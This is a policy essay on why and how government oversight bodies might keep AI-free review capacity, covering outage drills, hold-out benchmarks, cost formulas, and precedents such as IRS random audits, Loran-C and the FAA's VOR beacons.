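Without the AI, the 100 reviewers can handle 500 of every 900 new cases, or about 56%. If the office takes cases in the order they arrive, the longest wait is about 12 days. That is far too long for a report of a gas leak, though tolerable for a late tax form.

Triage moves the delay to the people it harms least, though it doesn't reduce the work. Suppose 30% of the cases are urgent, or 270 a week, and reviewers always take those first. Then 54 reviewers can keep up with the urgent cases, and the other 46 finish 230 of the remaining 630 each week. After four weeks the backlog is still 1,600, but none of those cases are urgent. The longest wait for non-urgent cases rises from about 12 days to about 18.

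The calculation assumes that urgent cases take no longer than others. If they take twice as long to decide by hand, 270 a week would need 108 reviewers, and the office could not keep up even if it did nothing else. It would then have to borrow staff from another body, shorten the review or narrow its definition of urgent. A body should therefore time unaided work on urgent cases separately before it loses the tool.

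Staff also need a way to prioritize cases without the AI. An office that ranks cases by an algorithm's risk score will have no scores for new cases during an outage, and if it has stopped trusting the algorithm, it can't rely on the old scores either. Staff can make a rough ranking from a few facts on the form. They should start with cases involving immediate danger or a person in custody, then take those close to a legal deadline. The office can print or export a list of open cases with these facts every night and store it where an attack on the main network can't reach it.

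Some cases have deadlines that will pass before the backlog clears. A tax authority may lose the right to collect after a certain date, and a company may be entitled to a decision within a fixed period. The Kansas Supreme Court could extend deadlines by its own order, but most regulators can't change a limit set by the legislature. They would need an emergency power to extend it, granted in advance, or they would have to treat those cases as urgent.

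### What a drill has to test

The backlog estimate depends on reviewers deciding five cases a week without AI, a rate few offices will have measured recently. If they manage only four, the backlog after four weeks is 2,000 cases and takes 20 weeks to clear. An inspectorate that requires its examiners to decide two randomly chosen real files a month without AI could time that work and update the estimate monthly. The random selection would also include hard files, which staff tend to avoid when they can choose their own in a drill.

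A drill has to test whether staff can get to their files, as well as how fast they work. Staff should open real files with the AI and everything that depends on it switched off, including its summaries, search and the text it has extracted from scanned pages. At the FDA, this would mean finding an application's documents in HALO without Elsa. If a drill turns off only the chat window, an office could pass it and still be unable to find documents in a real outage.

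A body that relies on a second model as a backup needs a separate exercise for it. Staff can run files with known answers through both models and compare what each one misses, as the FDA's REN Bench might allow. They should repeat this whenever either supplier updates its model, since the updated model may behave differently. They should also check which of the office's other products use the same supplier. The Andesite example shows that a second product can depend on the same model as the first.

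The plan should also name an official, and a deputy, with the authority to switch to manual review. An outage is obvious, but if the tool is still running and people no longer trust it, someone has to decide that the evidence is bad enough to turn it off, even though a backlog will start to build immediately. The plan should set the error rate that triggers this decision and specify who may turn the tool back on and after what test. In the drill, managers can give the official a sample of cases with a worrying number of misses and time the decision.

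Finally, the drill should check what staff do under pressure without their usual tool. Some will turn to whatever AI they have on their own phones, just as many ICML reviewers used AI despite a rule against it. That would put confidential files on an outside company's servers. If the office withdrew its AI because it no longer trusted it, it could also bring back the errors the office was trying to avoid. Staff will have less reason to do this if the office lowers its targets as soon as the fallback begins.

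## What an AI-free track costs

Hold-out sets, practice files and outage drills all take up reviewers' time, and reviewers get through fewer cases without AI than with it. The extra cost depends mainly on the share of cases that the body handles without AI (s) and on how many times more an unaided case costs than an assisted one (k). If each of N cases would cost c with AI, the total with an AI-free track is:

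N × c × (1 − s) + N × c × k × s = N × c × [1 + s(k − 1)]

An AI-free track raises the cost of casework by a fraction s(k − 1), where s is the share of cases handled without AI and k is the cost of such a case relative to one handled with AI. If a body handles 5% of its cases without AI and each costs three times as much, its casework costs rise by 0.05 × 2, or 10%.

The formula applies when the unaided review replaces the assisted one. A body that wants both reviews of the same file pays for both, so the increase is sk, or 15% in the example. If the two reviews disagree on 10% of those files and a third person settles the disagreements without AI, this adds 1.5 percentage points. Drawing the sample, blocking the AI tools and analysing the results cost about the same however few cases the track covers, so a track is relatively more expensive for a small body.

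Few oversight bodies know their own k. Engstrom and Ho say a hold-out set can reveal how much time an AI tool saves, so an AI-free track can also show how much extra time it takes.

### How the bill changes as AI gets cheaper

Suppose a body handles 100,000 cases a year, does 5% of them without AI, and pays $300 for each unaided case regardless of the price of AI.

| Cost of an assisted case | k | Bill with no AI-free track | Extra cost of the track | Increase |
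|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 2 | $15 million | $0.75 million | 5% |
| $100 | 3 | $10 million | $1 million | 10% |
| $30 | 10 | $3 million | $1.35 million | 45% |
| $3 | 100 | $0.3 million | $1.49 million | 495% |

The percentage increase has no upper limit, but the extra cost can never exceed $1.5 million, the price of 5,000 unaided cases. In the last row, the track nearly sextuples the bill, to about $1.8 million, but the body would spend $30 million without AI. A finance director who looks only at the percentage will miss that saving.

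The number of cases a benchmark needs depends on how precise the estimate has to be, so it doesn't have to be a fixed share of the caseload. Henderson and colleagues cite US government guidance from 2018 that asked agencies to estimate their rates of improper payments to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That takes about 1,070 randomly chosen cases if the rate is near 50%, and about 380 if it is near 10%. These numbers are almost the same whether a body has 100,000 cases or ten million.

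### The benchmark and the fallback

A fallback costs more because it has to have enough people to do all the essential work. In the outage example, 270 of the office's 900 weekly cases are urgent, and deciding those without AI takes 54 people. The table shows how many reviewers the office needs, as the AI improves, beyond the number who could handle all 900 cases with it. The benchmark is 1,000 cases a year, and a reviewer works 50 weeks.

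| Assisted cases per reviewer per week | Reviewers needed with AI | Extra for the benchmark | Extra for the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 45 | 3 | 9 |
| 50 | 18 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 45 |

In the first row, the fallback adds no cost because the office already employs enough people to do the urgent work by hand. In the third row, the office needs three times as many people as it does on a normal day. If a reviewer costs $120,000 a year, the benchmark adds about $430,000 to a payroll of $2.2 million, and the fallback adds $4.3 million.

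If the 36 extra reviewers spent their time on unaided casework, they would decide 180 cases a week, a fifth of the total, and stay in practice. The office could also share a reserve of trained reviewers with similar bodies. That would help if one office's system failed, but not if all the bodies used the same supplier and lost its model on the same day.

The FAA faced a similar choice about its VOR stations, ground radio beacons that pilots used for navigation before satellites. In a December 2011 notice, it estimated that operating nearly 1,000 of them cost more than $110 million a year and that replacing them all would cost over $1 billion. Its 2016 policy was to keep about 590, enough for an aircraft that loses satellite navigation to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. If each beacon costs about the same to run, the smaller network costs roughly $65 million a year in 2011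 prices. The FAA saved money by requiring the fallback only to get aircraft safely down, rather than to support normal traffic. The $65 million excludes the receivers that aircraft must carry and the training pilots need to use them.

### Ballots and mammograms

Staff time is the best available measure of what ballot audits cost, and the evidence is thin. An anonymous reference page, *Risk limiting audit*, estimates 50 to 100 staff hours to check 3,000 ballots and 70 to 130 hours to count 4,000 in full. Both estimates come to one to two minutes a ballot, or 33 to 67 cents at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

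At that rate, a ballot-comparison audit of a 55–45 race, which needs about 62 ballots, takes an hour or two of counting. A ballot-polling audit of a 51–49 race needs about 15,000 ballots and takes 250 to 500 hours, or $5,000 to $10,000. Georgia's 2026 audit of 20 contests, with 1,050,204 ballots, would cost $350,000 to $700,000, or roughly $17,500 to $35,000 a contest. The Georgia estimate is probably too high, since counting a whole batch is quicker than finding individual ballots. These figures exclude preparing the list of batches, transport and software, which can cost more than the counting in a small audit. In a Rhode Island pilot, officials took about three hours to pull and examine 240 ballots.

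A ballot audit is much cheaper when officials know which cards contain each contest. *Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2023) describes software that uses this information and demonstrates it on all 181 contests in Orange County, California, in 2020 and all 214 in 2022. Suppose a local race with a 10-point margin appears on 1% of the cards, and the audit needs 62 cards that contain it. Officials would have to draw about 6,200 cards if they sampled from all of them, but only 62 if they sampled from the cards with that race.

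An inspectorate could do the same for a rare kind of violation if its records show, for example, which firms store explosives. It should take that information from its own licence register, because an AI that sorted firms by activity might have missed some.

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI provides a measured value of k. In its interim results, published in 2023, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the group with standard double reading, with about 40,000 women in each group. Screening without AI therefore took about 1.8 times as many readings per woman, so k was about 1.8. A programme that kept 5% of women on double reading would add about 4% to its reading work. For 40,000 women, that is roughly 1,850 extra readings, or 37 hours at 50 readings an hour. The programme would keep 95% of the saving from AI, which was almost 37,000 readings in the trial.

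### Random tax audits

Random tax audits cost more because they take examiners away from collecting money. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) reports that the IRS trained over 3,000 enforcement auditors for its first National Research Program sample and expected to conduct about 39,000 face-to-face audits. It does not give the cost in dollars.

The forgone revenue depends on what those auditors would otherwise have done. The US Treasury's inspector general has suggested that each additional hour spent auditing a high earner brings in $5,000, according to *The Fiscal Impact of IRS Staffing Cuts* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the cuts. If each of the 4,000 random audits in a recent sample took 20 hours, an assumed figure, the same 80,000 hours could have raised up to $400 million from high earners. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, random audits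 found 29% as much tax as audits of the returns with the highest predictions. Applying that ratio reduces the loss to about $280 million a year.

The real loss is probably well below $400 million, since the IRS would eventually run out of high earners whose returns justify another hour of auditing. Even that amount is less than 0.1% of the annual tax gap, which GAO puts at $496 billion for 2014–2016.

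The random audits also raise revenue indirectly, by helping the IRS choose which other returns to audit. Henderson and colleagues explain that the IRS uses the random sample, not its ordinary audits, to train the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits. GAO found in 2003 that a large and growing number of enforcement audits were going to compliant taxpayers because the IRS was still using 1988 data. An estimate that counts examiners' hours but not the worse targeting without a sample will overstate the cost of the audits.

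### People the track inconveniences

Some costs fall on people outside the oversight body. Random audits often burden taxpayers who did nothing wrong. They may have to pay a tax professional, search for documents and cope with stress so that the IRS can improve how it chooses other people's returns. *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024), by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, calls these taxpayers "guinea pigs". The office wants Congress to compensate those whose audits lead to no change. It also suggests considering a waiver of any tax the audits uncover, unless there was fraud.

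Ordinary audits also burden compliant taxpayers. The Cato Institute's *IRS Funding*, which argues that more enforcement would harm law-abiding taxpayers, reports that 40% to 50% of partnership audits end with no recommended change. The burden of random audits should therefore be compared with that of targeted audits. At the rates in Henderson and colleagues' simulation, about 2,120 of 4,000 random audits would change the tax by less than $200, compared with 1,460 if the IRS audited the highest-scoring returns, so random selection would burden roughly 660 more of these taxpayers.

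Compensation would be cheap compared with the tax gap. In 1995 the House Budget Committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the expenses of people in an earlier random audit programme, but it was not adopted. Paying that sum to 2,120 people a year would cost about $6.4 million. Two bills in 2023 would instead have allowed a deduction of up to $5,000, which would save someone who pays a 22% rate at most $1,100 in tax. Waiving the tax itself might make people more forthcoming with the auditor, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service argues. But it would also reward those who were cheating when the IRS picked them.

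The IRS tried to reduce the burden by checking as much as it could without contacting taxpayers. For the 2001 sample, staff first gathered earlier returns, reports from employers and banks, and property and share-price data. They then decided whether to accept the return, ask for documents by post or arrange a meeting. The IRS still expected to meet the taxpayer in about 39,000 of the 47,000 cases then in the sample, although most of those audits would cover only the items it couldn't verify.

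Reducing contact also makes the measurement less complete. When newly trained staff tried the method on 44 returns that the IRS had already audited, they identified about three-quarters of the issues where auditors had found noncompliance. The IRS therefore planned line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns from the sample, including some that staff had accepted without contact, to find out what the lighter check missed. An inspectorate could similarly visit only a few of the randomly chosen firms whose paperwork seems complete.

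People whose cases go to the AI-free track may wait longer. If a separate team can finish 20 cases a week and the body draws 22 for it, after 50 weeks 100 cases are waiting and a new one takes five weeks to reach the front. The body can avoid this by giving unaided cases priority in the ordinary queue or by drawing fewer of them. Sending cases that fall behind back to the assisted track would make unaided review look better than it is, because the slowest cases are often the hardest and the benchmark would no longer include them. Leaving out urgent cases from the start is more defensible, as long as the body doesn't claim to have tested its AI on them.

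### When the AI is better than the reviewers

Engstrom and Ho reply to people who want everyone to have the benefit of the AI that nobody yet knows whether it is better. Each good benchmark result weakens that reply. Suppose an AI is eventually wrong in 1% of cases and unaided reviewers in 10%. A hold-out set of 1,000 cases a year would then contain about 100 wrong decisions instead of 10. If the cases are benefit claims, around 90 more people a year would get a wrong decision for the sake of the measurement. If they are inspections, a wrongly cleared firm may not object, but its workers and neighbours would bear the risk.

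The reviewers' decisions would also be a poor measure of the AI's accuracy. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the two will disagree on 10.8% of cases, and the AI will be right in 99 of every 108 disagreements. An office that counts each disagreement as an AI error would estimate the AI's error rate at almost 11 times its true value.

A more serious problem is that the office could hardly tell if the AI got worse. If the AI's error rate doubled to 2%, the disagreement rate would rise only from 10.8% to 11.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the office would need about 24,000 unaided cases from before the change and 24,000 from after. If unaided reviewers made no errors, it would need about 2,300 from each period.

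These error rates are invented, and no one has measured such a gap in an oversight body's real files. But human review is already an unreliable standard of accuracy in some work, including the IRS's random audits, which miss a great deal of unpaid tax.

One reply is to review the case both ways and act on the better decision. The office records the unaided decision before anyone opens the AI's, then looks into any difference before telling the person the result. This costs sk instead of s(k − 1), and it protects people as long as somebody can tell which decision is better. But a third reviewer who is also wrong 10% of the time would choose the wrong side in about 11 of the 108 disagreements. Adding the one case in which both reviews were wrong makes about 12 errors per 1,000, against 10 if the office had followed the AI. The third reviewer improves on the AI only if their error rate in disputed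 cases is below about 8%, and disputed cases are usually harder than average.

Double review works better where someone can check the disputed point directly. If the AI reports that a safety certificate has expired and the unaided reviewer missed it, checking the certificate settles the dispute, although the reviewer might never have found the problem alone. Double review fails for judgements about credibility or risk, where the third reviewer has only the same file to consult. An office could also let the AI's decision stand and use the unaided one only for measurement, which removes most of the unfairness. But reviewers who know that their decisions have no effect may take less care, which would make the measurement less reliable.

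Measuring **later outcomes**, such as accidents at sites an inspectorate has cleared, avoids the reviewers' errors, but these outcomes are rare. Suppose an AI misses 200 violations a year and 2% of them lead to a recorded accident. The office should expect four accidents a year, or eight if the misses double. An alarm set at nine accidents would go off about one year in 50 if the misses hadn't increased, but it would catch the doubling only about 41% of the time.

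Outcomes can also reveal only one kind of error. A person refused a benefit may appeal, but nobody appeals against a favourable decision. Some decisions have no observable outcome. If a regulator decides that a firm's disclosure was not misleading, later events may never show whether it was right.

The third reply is to **keep the track for what the AI can't be trusted to report**. An AI that is right 99% of the time on average could still be wrong nearly every time about a particular group of firms, such as those that have learned how to word their filings to get past it. Reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time overall may do much better than the AI on those files. The same applies when the regulated firm supplied the AI, or when reviewers are checking whether somebody has tampered with it. Average accuracy is a poor guide in these cases because someone benefits from the error and can repeat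 it.

But the office has to know which cases those are. It can list conflicts of interest in advance and assign unaided reviewers a share of the filings from firms with something to gain, but it can't list a weakness that no one has discovered. If the weakness affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them among more than 100 disagreements, most of which would be the reviewers' own mistakes. The office would have to look for what the ten had in common, such as an adviser or a phrase, instead of counting disagreements. Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge a highly technical file without AI, in which case keeping it on the unaided track mostly adds delay.

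The objection applies mostly to the benchmark. During an outage, the alternative to an unaided decision is no decision, so the AI's better record on normal days is irrelevant. Examiners can keep in practice on old files with known answers, which takes staff time but gives nobody a worse decision. An office with a very accurate AI could therefore stop issuing unaided decisions in ordinary cases and keep paying for the fallback, which by then would cost more than the benchmark.

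## Whether AI-free capacity survives budget cuts

An office pays for its fallback every year but benefits from it only when the AI fails. Suppose the fallback costs $4.3 million a year, as in the earlier example, and each year brings a 5% chance of a failure serious enough to need it. A director who abolishes the fallback and leaves after four years saves about $17 million and has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of never seeing such a failure.

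The director may be right. With a 5% chance of failure, the fallback is worth its $4.3 million cost only if it would prevent more than $86 million of harm per failure ($4.3 million / 0.05). A fallback at an office that processes late tax forms is unlikely to prevent that much harm, but one at an inspectorate of chemical plants could do so by preventing a single accident. However, the 5% is a guess, and the director has little reason to estimate it carefully because somebody else will probably be in charge when a failure happens.

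### Savings booked before they arrive

Finance departments can also cut staff before anyone knows how much work the AI saves. Suppose 180 reviewers each decide five cases a week without AI, or 900 in total. A supplier promises to double their output, so the finance department cuts 90 posts. If each remaining reviewer manages eight cases a week instead of ten, the office finishes 720 and falls behind by 180 a week, or 9,000 over a 50-week year.

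An AI-free track is an obvious target for cuts at that point. If the office decides 20 cases a week without AI, that takes four reviewers, who could decide 32 with AI. Abolishing the track would reduce the weekly shortfall only from 192 cases to 180, but a manager with a growing backlog may still do it.

Official policy can also work against AI-free capacity. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, as UK prime minister, said that nobody in government should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better, faster and to the same standard. The same month, his government told departments to cut their administration budgets by 15% by the end of the decade. Taken literally, Starmer's rule forbids people from reviewing a hold-out set without AI wherever the AI is good enough. But a department can't know that the AI meets the same standard without comparing its work with unaided human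 work, so the rule needs an exception for that comparison.

### Landau's defence of redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with a flight that went through emergency routines before landing. The pilot told him that something was wrong with the rudder and that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau attributed an airliner's reliability to its being "a very redundant system".

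Landau argued for a benchmark as well as a fallback. In a passage quoted by the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk in *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that a plan becomes an experiment as soon as an agency puts it into effect, and that nobody can tell which course is best without "controls". He warned that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". The blog applies this to the F-35 fighter, arguing that the Pentagon committed itself early to a single programme and so has no alternative to compare it with.

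The efficiency argument against AI-free capacity is that the money could be spent on other work. An inspectorate that keeps 36 reviewers in reserve could have used them to visit more factories. Duplication can also weaken responsibility, as Sagan argued about nuclear guards. Landau's argument for redundancy works best when the duplicates fail independently, and the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not.

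Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on redundancy had treated agencies' behaviour as fixed. In his model, agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Duplication can help a legislature when the agencies don't share its aims, but it helps less when one of them does, because each agency may leave the work to the others. By this reasoning, an AI-free track is most useful where the AI's supplier, or the managers who bought it, would rather not hear about its mistakes, but those managers are also the most likely to cut the track.

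### The random audits the IRS dropped

For over 30 years, the IRS measured tax compliance by auditing random samples of returns line by line. The round planned for 1994 returns was to be the most ambitious yet, with about 153,000 returns from individuals and businesses. The previous round for individuals, on 1988 returns, covered about 50,000.

On 23 October 1995 the IRS postponed the new round indefinitely. According to GAO, the agency's budget was tight, and Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers had pressed it to cancel. Using IRS cost information, GAO estimated that the round would have cost $558 million for staff and another $1.45 billion in revenue that the auditors would have raised on ordinary audits, or about $2 billion in total.

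A smaller programme might have survived. The IRS had proposed one in 1991 because critics called the audits costly, intrusive and slow. In July 1995, GAO told Congress that these criticisms did not justify a smaller programme (*Tax Compliance*, 1995). The programme ended three months later. In April 1996, GAO set out several cheaper designs. One would have skipped most returns that looked accurate, cutting the sample to about 58,000 and the total cost by two-thirds.

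The IRS used the audits to update the formulas it uses to choose returns for ordinary enforcement audits. Congress used the data to estimate the revenue effects of new tax laws, and the Commerce Department used them to adjust its national economic statistics. After the cancellation, the IRS dropped a plan to test whether grouping taxpayers by industry would improve selection. Its new district research offices also lost much of the data they had been set up to study.

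The formulas became less accurate as they aged. GAO reported in 2002 that about 19% of enforcement audits of 1994 returns led to no change in tax, and that the figure rose to 24% for 1998 returns. The agency expected it to reach 27% for 2005 returns. The IRS promised in 2002 that new random audits would let it avoid ordinary audits of at least 15,000 accurate filers each year.

By a rough estimate, cancelling the audits seems mainly to have moved the burden from one group of honest taxpayers to another. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, 53% of random audits changed the tax by less than $200. At that rate, the cancelled round would have burdened about 81,000 people who owed little or nothing extra. If outdated formulas led to 15,000 needless audits a year, those audits would burden as many people in a little over five years. Nobody has measured how much revenue the IRS lost through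 poorer targeting.

The IRS resumed random audits in November 2002, seven years after the cancellation, with a sample of about 47,000 returns and less contact with taxpayers than before. It had first planned to use a special group of examiners, partly to build lasting expertise. GAO reported in 2003 that ordinary auditors were instead doing the research audits alongside their other cases. The programme has lasted, but its annual sample later fell to about 4,000.

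### Loran-C

Loran-C was a radio navigation system that the US Coast Guard had run since 1957. A receiver worked out its position from differences in the arrival times of pulses from several ground stations. Loran-C was much less precise than the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS), but its powerful low-frequency signals were much harder to jam.

President Barack Obama declared the Loran-C navigation system obsolete in May 2009. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), Congress allowed the shutdown that October, provided the Coast Guard certified that it wouldn't harm safety at sea and the Department of Homeland Security certified that nobody needed the system as a backup for GPS. Both did, and the U.S. signal stopped on 8 February 2010.

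The government expected to save $190 million over five years by ending Loran-C. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), a think tank article, called that figure dubious because it left out the cost of closing, demolishing and cleaning up the stations. The government had also spent $160 million over the previous ten years partly modernising the network, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*. Most of that investment was now useless. Laboratories also lost a signal they had used to calibrate clocks and frequency equipment, according to NCSLI Measure's *The End of an Era*.

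The Coast Guard had reasonable arguments for closing Loran-C, which had few remaining users and wasn't designed as a backup for GPS. But its parent department hadn't yet decided whether the country needed a single national backup, and said it would keep studying the question after the shutdown. The case for closing also relied on the Department of Transportation's finding that enough alternative navigation aids existed, which for aircraft presumably included the VOR radio beacons. In December 2011, less than two years after Loran-C went off the air, the FAA proposed closing about half of those beacons. An oversight body could make the same mistake if it gave up its manual reviewers because a neighbouring body still had some.

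*LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a page on the government's GPS website, lists several times Congress has returned to the question since. In October 2010 Congress ordered a study of whether GPS needed a national backup, and in 2014 it restricted the demolition of the old stations. A 2018 law told the transportation secretary to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing signals, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The transportation department tested several companies' technologies in 2020. In 2025, fifteen years after the shutdown, the country still had no national replacement, and the Federal Communications Commission was still asking the public for ideas about alternatives to GPS.

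### The beacons the FAA kept

The FAA first planned to close more than 500 of its nearly 1,000 VOR beacons. Pilots' groups protested that the remaining network would be too small during a widespread GPS outage, according to AIN's *FAA Releases VOR Decommissioning Policy* (2016). After receiving 330 comments and consulting industry and the armed forces, the agency cut the planned closures to 308.

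The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016) explains how the agency chose which beacons to keep. The FAA first decided that an aircraft without GPS must still be able to navigate at 5,000 feet above the ground and reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. It then looked for the fewest beacons that would make this possible. It kept most beacons in the western mountains and those that the armed forces or ocean routes needed. It also planned to leave other navigation equipment in place at 296 of the 308 sites, according to *VOR Minimum Operational Network*, a page by AOPA, one of the pilots' groups that had protested.

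By July 2025 the FAA had closed 200 beacons and planned to close 102 more and keep 594, according to the FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025). It had meant to finish by 2025 but now expects to finish by 2030. The FAA decides each closure separately, with a study of who uses the beacon and a chance for the public to comment. If the beacons cost about the same to run, closing all 302 saves about a third of the operating bill, but pilots lose some airways and can no longer count on continuous coverage below 5,000 feet.

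The FAA also reminds pilots to practise with the beacons without loading the beacon approach into their GPS. The planned backup for airliners relies mainly on a separate network, made up of distance-measuring stations. The FAA has been slower to build this network than to protect the beacons. It had installed 17 of the 126 new stations it needs and does not expect to finish until 2035.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

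The IRS shrank from about 103,000 employees in January 2025 to about 77,000 in May, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2025). Much of the reduction came from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk that has since closed. By January 2026, the IRS had 17,517 people in auditing and collections, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal year 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in one year.

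If each of those 10,000 employees cost $120,000 a year, their departure saved about $1.2 billion, roughly a third of the fall in audit revenue. The comparison is uncertain because audits can take years and some of the money may still arrive. Treasury officials said enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal year 2026, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

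Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, told lawmakers that technology was helping the agency target audits more efficiently, according to KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Random audits are the best way to check whether he is right. It is unclear whether the IRS has kept its sample at 4,000 returns a year since the cuts. KBIA and CBS News both covered the inspector general's August 2026 report without mentioning the random audits, so the sample could shrink further without much public notice.

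The FDA, still short of staff after the layoffs and early retirements of 2025, had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Bilodeau quotes a lawyer who thinks the shortage is unlikely to end soon. Early retirement especially harms an AI-free track because it removes the staff with the most pre-AI experience, whom Engstrom and Ho wanted as benchmark reviewers.

The agency's use of AI grew in the same period. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, cites a count in which the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. But by July 2026 the commissioner who had championed it, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left, and a former FDA official told Bilodeau that it was unclear who governed AI across the agency. If so, it is also unclear who would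 decide to keep some reviewers working without it.

An agency that cuts staff by offering everyone the chance to resign can lose a capability without anyone deciding to end it, because the skills it loses depend on who accepts. Managers may not find out until they need someone who can do the job.

None of the oversight bodies described here has set aside money for a share of cases that must stay free of AI. The IRS's random audits and APHIS's random border searches come closest, but neither programme has a rule against AI. A small agency could be running a protected AI-free track without having announced it.

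### Survivors and casualties

The table compares the programmes on four features that might help one survive.

| Programme | Legal requirement | Cost | Outside users | Visible failure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS line-by-line audits (cancelled 1995) | None that specified these audits | About $2 billion for one round, including lost revenue | Congress, Commerce Department | None |
| IRS replacement audits (began 2002, later shrank) | General duty to measure results | Under a third as many returns | Same | Needless audits were rising |
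| Loran-C (closed 2010) | Congress allowed closure | About $38 million a year | Few navigators, some laboratories | None |
| Radio beacons (shrinking by a third) | Airways depend on them, and airlines must carry navigation that works without GPS | About $65 million a year for the reduced network | Pilots, armed forces | No major GPS outage |

The groups most likely to notice a cut seem to have mattered more than low cost or outside users of the data. Loran-C was cut even though it was cheaper than the beacons. Pilots already had the equipment to use the beacons and would have noticed losing them. The IRS audits were cancelled even though Congress used the data. Members who wanted better revenue estimates were also hearing from constituents who didn't want line-by-line audits, and taxpayers and tax preparers would gain from the cancellation immediately.

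An AI-free track in an inspectorate may resemble the audits more than the beacons. The firms it selects will notice the extra visits, but the public, which benefits from a more reliable inspectorate, will hardly know the track exists. An inspectors' union might defend it, but a finance department could dismiss the union's support as self-interest. A track in the courts is more likely to survive cuts because lawyers already have a reason to care whether anyone checks AI summaries of their clients' cases.

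Legal requirements probably help preserve manual capacity, as they did at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which kept teaching celestial navigation when the Naval Academy dropped it. None of the decisions in the table followed a disaster, so they provide little evidence about the effect of visible failures. The IRS brought back its audits after a slow decline, which it could measure because it already counted audits that led to no change. An oversight body that keeps no such count would have less evidence of a decline.

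These few cases are all American and aren't a fair sample. Each is documented in official notices, GAO reports or public comments because people argued about it. A programme that ended when two specialists retired and nobody replaced them would leave no such records. This is the selective labels problem again, so the surviving records probably overstate how often cuts meet public opposition, and may make outside users look more useful than they are.

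### Ways to protect a track

A statute makes it harder for managers to cancel an AI-free track, but the legislature can still decline to pay for it, as happened with the law on backup timing signals. The statute's wording also matters. APHIS's random searches grew out of a general law on measuring results, and the agency could still suspend its truck checks at six ports in 2018. A law for a benchmark could require at least 1,000 randomly chosen cases a year to be reviewed without AI, limit any suspension to 12 months, and require a public explanation for it.

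A law on fallback capacity should specify what the body must be able to do, as the FAA did when it chose its beacons. It could require the body to be able to decide every urgent case without AI for 30 days, and to prove this in an annual drill. Managers could meet the requirement with reserve staff, retired examiners or an agreement with another body. A rule that specified the number of reviewers would be easier to enforce but would soon be out of date.

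Rigid laws also have drawbacks. An agency might have to keep paying for a sample that is no longer useful, or keep giving people worse decisions after the AI has become better than its reviewers. A review every five years by an outside auditor would let the legislature change the design without leaving the decision to managers who want the money.

Ring-fenced money works best if the body sets it aside when it first counts the savings from AI. In the earlier example, an office that needs 180 reviewers without AI and 18 with it saves $19.4 million a year at $120,000 per reviewer. A reserve of 36 reviewers costs $4.3 million, or about 22% of that. Those reviewers could also decide the benchmark cases, so the office could fund both the reserve and the benchmark and record a saving of $15.1 million. If it records the full $19.4 million, the track will look like a new expense every year. The benchmark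 alone would cost about 2% of the saving.

Managers can still leave posts empty and, if the rules allow, spend the money elsewhere. The budget should therefore be tied to the number of cases completed without AI and the result of the drill. Fees paid by regulated firms make an oversight body somewhat less dependent on the annual budget, but they fall when business does. American agricultural inspection depends heavily on fees from travellers and importers, and the collapse in air travel in 2020 left it short of money until Congress provided funds.

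A steady programme is also easier to defend than an occasional large one. In 1996, GAO suggested that the IRS could audit a different group of taxpayers each year on a three-year cycle, covering 14,500 to 18,300 returns at a time. The annual cost would have been much lower than the cost that drew so much opposition in 1995. GAO warned that this would need a long-term commitment from managers, because if they abandoned the cycle after the first year, they would have data on only one group.

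If an oversight body publishes results from its AI-free track on a fixed date each year, outsiders can notice when they stop. The body should report its sample size, its AI's estimated miss rate and the margin of error, and send them to the legislature or the national auditor. Publication carries some risk, since managers may use a good result to call the track unnecessary and may be embarrassed by a bad one. Reporting the sample size even in years without a usable result would at least expose a quiet cut. If the IRS published its number of completed random audits every January, anyone could check whether the audits had survived 2025.
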